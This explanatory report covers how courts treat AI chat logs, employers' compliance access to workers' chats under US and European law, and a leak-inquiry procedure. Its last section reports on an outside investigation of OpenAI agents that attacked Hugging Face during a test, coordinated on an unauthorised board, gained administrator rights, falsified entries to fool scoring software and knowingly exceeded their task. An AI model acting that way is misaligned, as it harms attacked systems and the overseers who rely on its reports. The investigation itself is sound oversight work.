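Part of the conflict disappears when attorney-client privilege and work product are considered separately. Warner and Morgan won on work product, so their cases do not contradict Rakoff's ruling that a chat with Claude is not a chat with a lawyer. The waiver rulings are also easier to reconcile than they look, because Rakoff was discussing attorney-client privilege, which disclosure to almost any outsider can end, while Patti and Dominguez Braswell were discussing work product protection, which is harder to lose.

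*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and attributes the tension mostly to different circumstances. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. This explains *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), in which Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for a self-represented defendant's chats. But it doesn't account for *Tate*, where the company had lawyers and its executive's chats were still mostly protected.

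In *Tate*, Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately before ruling on June 3. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* attributes the result to Texas's own rule, which expressly covers material prepared by a party. *Tate* and *Heppner* therefore differ partly because different law governed them. But the federal civil rule has similar wording, so a represented plaintiff in federal court could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

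The difference between criminal and civil cases does not remove the conflict either. Rakoff openly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision that had protected a plaintiff's preparations even though no lawyer had directed them. A Massachusetts judge has also followed Rakoff in a civil case, in which the plaintiff had asked his romantic partner to upload material to ChatGPT for legal help. Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) reports that the judge ruled that neither the queries nor the answers were work product, partly because the plaintiff's lawyers were not involved.

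Dominguez Braswell and Rakoff disagree over whether work-product protection covers a party's own thinking or mainly the lawyer's. In federal civil cases, Dominguez Braswell's reading fits the rule's wording better. Rakoff's fits the doctrine's original purpose, but it produces an odd result for Maria. If she used ChatGPT to prepare her case before hiring a lawyer, those chats might be protected, but similar chats a week after hiring one might not be.

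Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports at least eight rulings in about four months, all by trial-level judges and none yet reviewed on appeal. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

### Would a business account have helped?

Rakoff relied on the terms of a consumer service. A business account that barred training and disclosure would have strengthened Heppner's claim to confidentiality, but Claude still would not have been a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers still would not have asked for the documents. An article in National Law Review therefore overstates the importance of the terms when it argues that the ruling depended on them and on the lack of direction by a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis.

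Whether a lawyer directed the chat matters more, because it affects both protections. If Maria's lawyer told her to write a timeline of her seizures with an AI service the law firm paid for, she could reasonably argue that both apply. Rakoff's remark about agents supports her argument, but he did not have to decide the question because Heppner had acted on his own.

Protection is clearer when lawyers write the prompts themselves. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) describes a May 2025 decision, in a California lawsuit against Anthropic, that protected prompts lawyers had written to investigate the case, along with the AI's answers.

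Expert witnesses get less protection because the other side is entitled to test their methods. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the court ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert had used in her analysis. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's ruling that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions. In that case, nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If Maria's lawyers hired a neurologist who used a chatbot to pick out the important medical records, they would need to save every prompt.

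Even a user who keeps their chats private may have to disclose what they put into them. Dorfman ordered the executive in *Tate* to identify every discovery document he had given ChatGPT. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) notes that some of those documents were under a protective order, and that it was still unresolved whether he had violated it.

*Assini* is the only one of these disputes in which the opponent sought the chats from the provider. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to supply the chats that John Recchio had used to draft his court papers, and any that mentioned them, their company or the case. Fischer blocked the whole request. Her reasoning fits the drafting chats, but New York protects only material prepared solely for litigation, and some chats that mentioned the company may have been about ordinary business. Dorfman's approach of reading the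 chats and releasing the unprotected pages seems fairer to both sides.

### Twelve cases in two years

In August 2026, The Washington Post counted a dozen court cases that cited chatbot logs, drawing on public records and local news stories. One user, a teenager identified as R.K.C., had sued social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers put into the record a chat in which he had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about the settlement money.

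The count doesn't measure how often police or litigants read chats. Waldvogel and De Vynck acknowledge that police and litigants don't have to present in court everything they obtain. The count would also miss chats that a judge protected, such as Warner's, and chats that helped bring about a quiet settlement. Local reporters probably notice strange or incriminating chats more than dull ones. Twelve is therefore a minimum, and a higher number next year might only mean that more people were using chatbots or more reporters were looking.

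A chat that appears in court doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. R.K.C.'s lawyer said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended.

### The case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. He argues that society decided to protect those conversations because it benefits from doing so, and that people now ask chatbots the same sensitive questions. Laura Abelson, an expert on evidence at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to create such a privilege, so legislators would probably have to.

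The best argument for the privilege is that, without it, people who can't afford a professional have less confidentiality than people who can. A rich employee can ask a lawyer whether a manager may refuse a shift change, and the employer will never see the question, but Maria asked ChatGPT, so her employer may read hers. Children have an especially strong claim, because a fifteen-year-old may not realise that a private question could end up in an expert's report for the other side.

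Lawmakers usually justify a privilege by the candour it encourages. That argument is weaker for chatbot conversations because people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, as Tran and colleagues' survey showed, though they may become more careful as they hear about cases like Heppner's.

### The case against it

Rakoff quotes the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025) that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". Unlike a lawyer, who can face discipline for breaking duties to a client, a chatbot owes its user no duties, and its provider can change its terms. OpenAI also pays contractors to read some chats, so a privilege alone could stop a judge from reading Maria's conversation while still allowing a contractor to read it when rating the chatbot's answers.

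If chats were protected, courts would also lose evidence, some of it very good. In a Michigan case, a tyre salesman's former employer accused him of taking its customers to a rival. During the lawsuit he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, and whether it could do so under a subpoena. The judge found compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information and awarded the employer some of its legal fees. In Florida, police said a man's messages to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend made his threats to her more credible. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

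Attorney-client privilege has an exception for people who use a lawyer to commit or conceal a crime. A similar exception for chatbots might cover both men, but it would not cover someone who described an event honestly to a chatbot and later gave a different account in court. Litigants probably hope to find that kind of contradiction most often.

A broad privilege could also benefit providers. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI warned Judge Wang that handing over millions of chats would set a "dangerous precedent" for lawsuits against AI companies. The privacy concern was genuine, but the chats were also evidence about OpenAI's conduct. A broad privilege could have made this objection much stronger, and might have let the company withhold a chatbot's advice to a user who later killed someone.

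Giving the privilege to users alone would solve only part of this problem. A user who sued OpenAI could waive it and produce the chats. But in a copyright case, the millions of people whose chats are sampled aren't in court to waive it, so the provider would presumably have to withhold their chats on their behalf. Legislators would need a separate rule for de-identified samples.

### Narrower versions

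Maria's single chat combined a medical question, a legal question and a draft letter, so a judge applying a privilege limited to health advice would have to divide it up. The privilege would also give her little protection in this lawsuit, because she has made her epilepsy part of the case. Warner had to release her medical records for a similar reason. The privilege would matter more where someone's health was a side issue, such as in a contract dispute.

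A privilege for legal questions would fill a clearer gap, since work-product protection applies only once someone expects a lawsuit. The privilege would cover Maria's question about whether her manager could refuse to change her shifts and, unless the exception for concealment applied, the salesman's questions about the deleted email.

Legislators could instead limit the privilege to services that accept professional duties, such as never training on chats, never letting staff read them without the user's consent and paying damages for a breach. This would answer Robbins's objection about duties, but not his point about human relationships. If only expensive services accepted the duties, though, the people with the best claim to the privilege would be the least likely to get it.

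The most modest reform would be a rule that notes don't lose a protection they would have had on paper just because they were written in a chatbot. Rakoff contrasted Heppner's documents with confidential notes a client writes for a lawyer, which can be privileged, and the rule would remove that distinction. Courts would lose little evidence, because they already do without such notes when they are on paper. Maria would still have to hand over her first chat about night shifts, just as she would a diary entry on the same subject.

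## Deciding when an employer may read workers' chats

Maria's employer would normally need a lawsuit to demand the chats on her personal account. It can read the chats on her work account without asking a judge, using only the right login or key, because it controls the account and the provider supplies software for retrieving what she typed. Employment and privacy laws, which are much stricter in Europe than in the United States, limit the employer, as do any rules it has set for itself.

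### What an employer can retrieve

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a service for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu that feeds workers' messages into the software companies use for lawsuits, leak detection and security alerts. Only a workspace owner, the most senior kind of administrator, can grant access to the messages. Workers can lock a chat with a PIN, but the PIN only works inside ChatGPT, so the employer can still retrieve the messages. The service keeps its logs for 30 days, so an employer that wants them for longer has to keep downloading them.

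The first version of the compliance tools, from July 2024, provided records that included conversations, uploaded files and memories, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). This seems to conflict with the enterprise terms in force until May 2026, under which, according to ConductAtlas, only users could view their own conversations. Workers who relied on those terms may have been wrong for nearly two years about who could read their chats.

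Anthropic keeps two kinds of record for Claude Enterprise. An activity feed shows who did what and when, such as starting a chat or uploading a file, and holds up to six years of events but no prompts or answers. To get the text, an owner of the organisation has to create a separate key. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says this key also retrieves many of the sessions in which Claude worked as an agent, with each tool call and its result. The transcripts leave out the model's reasoning and can't show what happened on a worker's machine after Claude replied. They also exclude some agents, including Claude Code when staff run it through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

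Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* warns that incognito chats on Claude's work plans appear in the organisation's data exports, so the mode doesn't hide them from an employer. Smaller organisations on the Team plan can't use the Compliance API, but their primary owner can request an export that may contain workers' conversations. Anthropic tells people about these exports when it sets up their accounts.

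Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and answers in a hidden folder in the worker's mailbox, where an investigator can search them by person, date and keyword. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* by davidrobbins (2026) points out that any broad search of the mailbox will also return them unless the investigator filters them out. An investigator looking only for emails can therefore end up reading the worker's chats too. Copilot also saves memories as entries in the user's contacts, and the user has to delete these separately from the chats, as in ChatGPT.

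| What Maria uses | What her employer can get | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Messages, including PIN-locked chats | Logs older than 30 days that it didn't download |
| Claude Enterprise | Chats, files, incognito chats and many agent sessions | The model's reasoning; the text of chats she has deleted |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts, answers and saved memories, from her mailbox | Copilot Pages, which Microsoft stores elsewhere |
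| Personal account on a work laptop | Whatever the monitoring software records | Chats on her other devices |
| Personal account on her own phone | Little or nothing; perhaps a visit to the site, if she uses the office network | What she typed |

The fourth row depends on device monitoring. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* (Adem, Mitchell and Pontious) lists keystroke logging and screen capture among the tools in use, and either could record a prompt that Maria types into a personal account on the firm's laptop.

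KEYT's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 US workers, in which 38% said they had put work information into a personal AI account and 23% said they had pasted in internal emails, memos or documents. A law firm that litigates business disputes commissioned the survey from an online panel, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though respondents had more reason to hide this behaviour than to invent it.

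Workers can also easily use the wrong account by accident. If the employer allows it, ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to both a work account and a personal one and switch between them. OpenAI advises workers to confirm which account is open before they start a chat, but someone who is worried and asking about seizures at 11:40 p.m. may not check.

### Why employers read chats and why workers object

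OpenAI's 2024 announcement lists the usual reasons employers want access: record-keeping rules in industries like finance and healthcare, legal holds, and the need to catch personal or financial data before it leaks. Agents have added another reason, because if a worker's agent quotes a customer the wrong price, the firm has to find out what the agent did and who told it to.

Most of these reasons justify much less reading than the tools allow. A legal hold requires the firm to keep chats and its lawyers to read the relevant ones. Record-keeping rules mostly require storage, although US brokers must also review some staff communications. To explain an agent's mistake, an employer may need to read only one session transcript.

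Leak prevention is the one reason an employer could use to justify reading every chat, but it is weaker than it seems. A worker who pastes a customer list into the firm's own ChatGPT account usually isn't leaking it, because the firm chose the provider and signed a contract with it. Pasting the list into a personal account may well be a leak, but the firm's compliance tools can't monitor that account. An employer that read every work chat would mostly be searching where leaks are least likely, and might push more staff towards their own accounts.

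Monitoring software can leak workers' data. Bussewitz (2026), in *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*, describes how researchers at three US universities investigated nine widely used monitoring products. They signed up as an employer, logged in as a worker and recorded what each app sent out. All nine passed identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. A third of them could track a worker's precise location outside working hours or while the app ran in the background.

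Workers object partly because of what they ask chatbots about. Khalili and Barnes (2026), writing from the employer's side in *Employees Are Asking AI About Their Workplace Rights*, note that some people consult AI to understand their options before filing a complaint. An employer that reads such a chat learns about a possible complaint before the worker has decided to make it. It may also see questions about a diagnosis, a colleague's salary or how to start a union before the worker has chosen to raise them. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, says monitoring workplace messages has "a chilling effect" and treats it as an issue of workers' rights as well as privacy.

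They also worry that an employer will collect information for one purpose and use it for another. Bussewitz describes Arianna Anaya, a writing teacher whose college read her comments on students' essays through its course software. A colleague printed the comments out and criticised their casual tone, and a few months later the college didn't renew her contract. Anaya doesn't know whether the monitoring led to that decision, and a worker who loses a promotion after a chat search would be in the same position.

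### US law on getting access

Federal law gives a US worker little protection on a work account. The main statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, covers messages intercepted in transit and, in a part called the Stored Communications Act, stored messages. Adem and colleagues explain that broad exceptions let employers monitor communications on systems they own and intercept them in the ordinary course of business. Consent is another exception, for which employers often rely on a policy the worker accepted on joining.

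Fetching last week's chats through a compliance tool probably isn't interception, because courts generally apply that term only to capturing a message in transit. Anthropic also offers inference hooks, which come closer to interception because they send each prompt to the employer's security server before Claude processes it, so that the server can block it. An employer that uses hooks would be wise to have workers' consent on record.

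Personal accounts are different. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York held that an employer violated the Stored Communications Act by opening a former employee's private email with a login saved on a company computer. If Maria stays logged in to her own ChatGPT account on the firm's laptop, her manager should assume it is off limits too. Courts haven't settled whether the Act covers chatbots, so the firm could argue that it doesn't, but it would be taking a large risk to read a few chats.

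Several further tests depend on the state and the kind of employer.

- **Notice.** New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine are among the states that require employers to tell workers about monitoring. New York wants written notice when the worker is hired, and the worker's acknowledgement of it.
- **Public employers.** The Fourth Amendment applies to them. Under *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a public employee may have a reasonable expectation of privacy at work, depending on how the workplace actually operates, and a search must be reasonable in scope.
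- **Intrusiveness.** Private employers face state privacy claims. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), California's supreme court found no liability for a hidden camera in an office, but it made clear that surveillance with a legitimate aim can still be unlawful if it intrudes too far.
- **Lawyers.** In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's supreme court protected emails between a worker and her lawyer that she had sent from a personal account on a company laptop. The employer's policy was ambiguous, and owning the laptop did not decide the matter.

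In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld as reasonable a police department's search of an officer's messages on a work pager. The department wanted to know whether its message allowance was too small for the job, so it read two months of messages, leaving out those sent off duty. The search had a work-related purpose and covered roughly what the department needed to read.

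Many employers would struggle to meet the notice test, whether or not their state imposes one. In the survey that KEYT reports, only 36% of workers said their employer had a clear written policy on what they could share with AI tools. An employer without such a policy probably hasn't written a notice about monitoring either. Khalili and Barnes advise employers to tell staff how long the platform keeps chats and who can open them, which would help with both the policy and the notice.

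### Chats about pay and organising

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers in the US when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and government employees. Because the Act protects "concerted" activity, it is unclear whether a worker typing alone to an AI is protected.

The National Labor Relations Act probably protects a worker's chat with an AI if the chat prepares for group action. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, has long treated one person's attempt to start group action as concerted activity. If Maria asked ChatGPT to draft a message urging her colleagues to seek higher night pay together, she could reasonably claim protection for the draft. Protection would be much harder to claim for her letter about her own shifts and epilepsy, although disability law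 might protect her instead.

Recent rulings on ordinary workplace messages suggest how the board might treat such a draft. Vermont Information Processing, a software firm, dismissed a worker for creating a spreadsheet in which staff shared their salaries, then dismissed three more who had commented on the dismissal in chats (NLRB, 2026). In May 2026 a federal appeals court enforced part of the board's order against the firm. In another case, an NLRB judge ordered a software company to reinstate a worker whose messages had criticised management over performance reviews and possible layoffs, finding that she was raising concerns other employees shared (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Workplace Chats May Be Protected Activity*, 2026).

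None of these messages went to a chatbot. *Warner* and *Morgan* involved chatbots and current or former employees, but in both disputes the employer had to request the chats in a lawsuit, so neither case settles what an employer may read on an account it controls.

Watching workers organise can break the law even if the employer never punishes anyone. On July 2, 2026, the National Labor Relations Board found that a security guard working for Amazon had unlawfully spied on an employee's union activities, and that a second guard had unlawfully given workers the impression that the company was watching their union activities (summarised in NLRB, 2026). A manager could create the same impression by remarking that a worker had been "asking ChatGPT some interesting questions about unions". Ordinary monitoring for other reasons is usually lawful, but monitoring becomes suspect if the employer starts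 or expands it because of organising.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has become friendlier to employers on who may use company technology, and for what. In October 2026 it upheld a Tesla rule that restricted use of the company's technology at a New York plant where workers were organising. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* says the board applied a 2019 ruling. This was probably the December 2019 decision that workers have no statutory right to use an employer's IT for union activity, described in The Verge's *Labor board rolls back employee email rights after Google recommendation* (2019).

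Under that approach, Maria's firm could forbid staff to use its ChatGPT accounts for organising, as long as it didn't single out union messages while tolerating other personal use. The ban wouldn't entitle the firm to search for people who break it. Searching everyone's chats for the word "union" would look very much like the surveillance the board still forbids.

The test for written policies may soon change as well. *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) explains the test the board adopted in *Stericycle* (2023). The board presumes that a rule is unlawful if it has a reasonable tendency to deter workers from using their rights. The employer can rebut that presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest that no narrower rule would serve.

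A ban on pasting customer data into unapproved chatbots would probably pass, but a ban on discussing pay with a chatbot probably wouldn't. Khalili and Barnes recommend that employers keep legal questions off AI unless the employer's lawyer directs them. That makes sense for a personnel manager handling a claim. But if a firm applied the rule to Maria, she would need approval from the firm's lawyer, who represents the other side, before asking a chatbot whether she could refuse night shifts.

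In August 2026, the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the board to overturn *Stericycle*, and the request was still pending in early September. In February, she had told regional officials to focus on obvious violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026). Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* counts *Stericycle* among the decisions at risk from the board's new Republican majority. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that this majority overturned a precedent for the first time in September, ending tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. A worker who writes something abusive in an otherwise protected message now has less protection than a year ago.

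### The European test

Under European law, workers keep some privacy even on an employer's system. The leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), concerned a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. He also used it to write to his brother and fiancée, partly about his health and sex life. The employer recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

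The European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect the employee's private life. He knew about the ban, but it didn't appear that the employer had told him beforehand how extensive its monitoring was or that it might read what he wrote. The court listed six factors that national courts should examine, and they are easy to apply to AI chats.

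| Factor | What the court asks | What it means for AI chats |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did the employer explain the monitoring before it began? | A ban on personal use isn't enough; the policy has to say that the employer may read prompts |
| Extent | How much did it read, for how long, and how many people saw it? | A few days of some people's chats are easier to defend than a permanent feed of everyone's |
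| Reasons | Did it have legitimate grounds? | Reading text needs weightier grounds than counting logins |
| Alternatives | Would something less intrusive have worked? | Check file records and activity logs first |
| Consequences | What happened to the worker, and did the results serve the stated aim? | A leak inquiry shouldn't end in a warning about personal use |
| Safeguards | Could the employer reach the content without warning the worker? | Require approval, and record who opened what |

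Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis and a stated purpose before anyone opens a chat. Consent rarely counts as a legal basis because workers can't easily refuse, so employers usually argue that their legitimate interests outweigh the workers' interests. Health data and data on trade union membership require further justification, and a search of thousands of chats will almost certainly find both. Large or systematic monitoring may also require a written risk assessment first.

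ULC Legal's *ChatGPT at work* (2026) applies these rules to Slovakia. An employer there also needs serious reasons connected with the particular nature of its business before it monitors staff, and must discuss the scope, method and duration of the monitoring with staff representatives. The law firm concludes that wanting to prevent a leak doesn't automatically entitle an employer to read all prompts. It suggests trying milder measures first, such as blocking unapproved sites, warning workers before they enter sensitive data, or using software to detect types of data without a person reading the whole text.

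IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* describes a Microsoft tool that stops Copilot from answering a prompt containing sensitive information. Anthropic's inference hooks could do something similar. Both can prevent some mistakes, which reading a log afterwards can't do. How intrusive they are depends on what the employer keeps, because a security server that stores every prompt it receives creates another log.

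### Works councils and the AI Act

In many European countries an employer must involve a works council, a body that staff elect to represent them, before introducing monitoring technology. German law gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems for monitoring behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement or a ruling from an arbitration panel. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. The rule seems to cover ChatGPT Enterprise when its compliance logs are available to administrators.

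A Hamburg labour court reached the opposite result on different facts in January 2024. The employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, and the works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused, in part because the employer couldn't see what staff typed and so couldn't use ChatGPT to monitor them. The ruling gives employers an incentive to send staff to personal accounts, because they can then avoid negotiating with the works council. Personal accounts protect workers from monitoring by the employer, but they leave company documents with a provider the employer has no contract with.

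A French court was stricter about timing in February 2025, when it suspended a company's pilot of several AI tools because the company had started using them before it finished consulting the works council. That dispute was about introducing the tools, not reading chats, but a council could make the same argument if it discovered that a compliance key was already in use.

The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. An ordinary chatbot that helps Maria draft letters isn't high-risk, but software that read her prompts to rate her performance probably would be, because the Act lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027. Until then, workers have to rely on data protection and national labour law for notice.

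The EU's AI Act already prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this ban as covering inferences from biometric signs such as voice or typing rhythm, so it might not cover software that infers from a chat's words alone that a worker is angry with her manager.

### The British regulator's guidance

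Britain has its own version of the GDPR and is still bound by the European Court of Human Rights, so the *Bărbulescu* factors matter there too. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on monitoring workers that covers chatbots, though it isn't specific to them. The office says employers should pick the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose, tell workers what they monitor and why, and assess the risks in writing before starting monitoring that is likely to be intrusive.

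Under the guidance, an employer may monitor workers secretly only in exceptional circumstances, for instance when it suspects a crime or gross misconduct and telling people would ruin the investigation. Senior management should authorise the monitoring, which should be short and narrowly targeted. The regulator also says that an employer that collects information for one purpose shouldn't use it for another unless doing so is clearly in the worker's interest or the information reveals something no employer could reasonably ignore.

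### A leak inquiry from start to finish

Suppose a confidential price list from Maria's firm turns up at a competitor. The firm's 5,000 workers each send about 20 prompts a day to Claude Enterprise. Its security chief proposes to read the past month's chats to find out whether anybody used Claude to summarise the list or had an agent send it out.

Searching 30 days of chats from 5,000 workers, at 20 prompts per worker per day, would mean reading 3 million prompts. At half a minute each, that would take 25,000 hours. But only 40 people ever had the file, and it appeared at the competitor five days after it was created. Limiting the search to those people and days leaves 4,000 prompts, which one person could read in about 33 hours. Most of the reduction comes from searching fewer people, which cuts the total by a factor of 125, while searching fewer days cuts it by a factor of six.

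Nobody needs to read all 4,000 either. The firm could proceed like this:

1. Check the records of who opened, copied or emailed the file. They may identify the leaker without anyone opening a chat.
2. Put the request in writing. It should name the file, the 40 people, the five dates, the search terms and those who will read the results.
3. Get two approvals, one from the firm's data protection officer or a lawyer and one from a senior person in personnel. Neither should manage any of the 40 or be on the list.
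4. Have someone other than the investigator retrieve the chats, run the search and pass on only the matches.
5. Afterwards, delete the key and the unmatched chats, and compare the access log with the request.

The fourth step is harder than it sounds because a key can't be limited to named workers with any of the listed permissions. Anthropic's *Set up the Compliance API* describes how an owner can choose whether a key can read chats, delete them or both, and whether it covers one part of the organisation or all of it. Whoever holds a key that can open Maria's chats can also open those of everybody else in that part of the organisation. The key therefore doesn't enforce the limit of 40 people, and somebody has to check the log to see whether it was followed. Keys also don't expire on their own, so a forgotten one would still work next year.

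Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains that a request for the list of chats covers the whole organisation unless it names users, which is the wrong default for this search. One request can name up to ten users, so the firm would need four to cover the 40 people. The requests can filter chats by start date, but someone may have pasted the price list into a chat they started weeks earlier. The firm should therefore list the 40 people's older chats too, keep those that changed during the five days, and download only the messages from those days. The list includes titles, so even listing the chats could reveal that somebody has one called "Epilepsy and night shifts".

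Software can search for the file's name or for prices that appear only in that file. Suppose the search finds 60 matching prompts from nine people, and the other 3,940 stay unread. The investigator may need surrounding text to understand a match. Microsoft's equivalent tool can add everything in the same Copilot interaction within 12 hours of a match. For a person who keeps one chat open all day, that could include all 20 of the day's prompts, so the investigator should ask for context one match at a time.

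Search terms can also bring up unrelated chats. Maria is one of the 40, and during those five days she used Claude to draft the message to her colleagues about night pay. The price list has a column headed "night rates". If the investigator searched for that phrase, the firm would read her draft, which US labour law may protect, even though the inquiry is not about pay. Searching for exact prices from the list instead would avoid this.

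A match gives the investigator a reason to talk to the nine people, but it doesn't make them suspects yet. They had the file because their jobs required it, and the firm bought Claude for tasks like summarising a price list. A tool call that emailed the list to an outside address would be far stronger evidence, though even then the agent might have misread an instruction.

A search that finds nothing doesn't clear anyone. The leaker may have used a personal account, photographed the screen or never used a chatbot. They may also have deleted the chat, and Anthropic's tool would then show that it existed but couldn't return the text. The security chief might then ask to search all 5,000 workers' chats after all. The approvers should refuse unless new evidence shows that the file spread beyond the original 40, because otherwise the extra prompts would come from people who didn't have the file.

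### Whom to tell and what to leave alone

Before any inquiry, every worker should know that the firm can retrieve their chats, including locked and incognito ones, and on what grounds it will do so. If there is a works council or a union, the firm should agree on the procedure with it in advance, to avoid negotiating during a leak. The approvers can delay telling the 40 people about the search if the leaker might destroy evidence. Once that risk has passed, all 40 should be told about the search, including the dates and search terms. The nine whose prompts matched should see the matching passages before the firm decides anything about those workers.

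Few US employers have to do all this. Outside the states with notice laws, workers may never find out that their employer searched their chats. Firms still have reason to tell them voluntarily, because stories about secret searches spread, and staff who hear them may move their work to personal accounts, where the firm can't see it.

Discipline should be confined to the leak. The firm shouldn't use anything else it comes across to punish or assess a worker, and in particular the following:

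- health, pregnancy or disability;
- pay comparisons, organising and complaints about managers;
- conversations with or for a lawyer;
- harmless personal use, such as planning a holiday.

If the reviewer finds that one of the 40 has been stealing from customers or threatening a colleague, the firm can hardly ignore it, and a worker has no strong claim to hide a crime on the employer's own system. The British guidance allows for such cases, and a sensible policy would too. But the reviewer shouldn't decide alone what counts as serious. The two approvers should decide separately whether the firm may use the discovery, and they should allow it only for conduct much worse than lateness or rude remarks about the boss.

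Without a rule like this, a manager who wanted to get rid of Maria could use the leak as an excuse to search her chats. The rule also protects the firm. If it dismisses her two months later for an unrelated reason, she may claim that the real reason was her epilepsy or her message about night pay. The firm's best defense would be records showing that the people who dismissed her never saw her chats, which is possible only if the reviewers kept quiet about what they read.

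## Giving regulators and outside investigators access to logs

Employers who search work chats usually want to know what a worker did, but regulators and outside investigators mostly want to know what the provider or its AI did. They can often find this out without opening anyone's chats.

| Who is asking | Power to get records | Records to start with | When users' chats are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
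| A regulator investigating a breach of law | Compulsory demands under a statute | Policies, incident files, internal test results, staff messages | When the case depends on what the AI told particular users |
| An independent evaluator investigating an incident | Usually a contract with the developer | Transcripts of the developer's own agents, staff interviews, the model itself | When the incident happened on a customer's account |
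| A researcher studying use or harm | Usually none beyond permission from the provider or users | Test conversations, summaries, chats that users donate | When the question is how people really use the system |

### What OpenAI gave METR

OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their agreement with OpenAI set seven questions, covered June 26 to July 13, and let the company redact anything that wasn't already public. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

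The main records OpenAI supplied were a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. None of the records came from customers' chats, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test.

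OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would favour agents that took part in the attack, so the transcripts were a poor basis for estimating how many had not taken part. After the investigators noted gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some the investigators already had.

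To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points, which doesn't undermine the main findings.

Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring software worked. In July, The Decoder had reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

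The agents' commands alone would probably not have revealed this motive. The investigators needed the agents' written reasoning, which also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Written reasoning can mislead, as it did in Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, but here the investigators could compare it with what the agents told each other.

Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small test, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scoring software, not people. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board but couldn't rule it out. Developers should store a second copy of such logs where their agents can't change it.

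### What METR could not check

The investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody outside the company could rerun the model with different instructions to test the explanation of its motives, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes precedents for such access, in which OpenAI and three other developers let METR use their most capable internal models.

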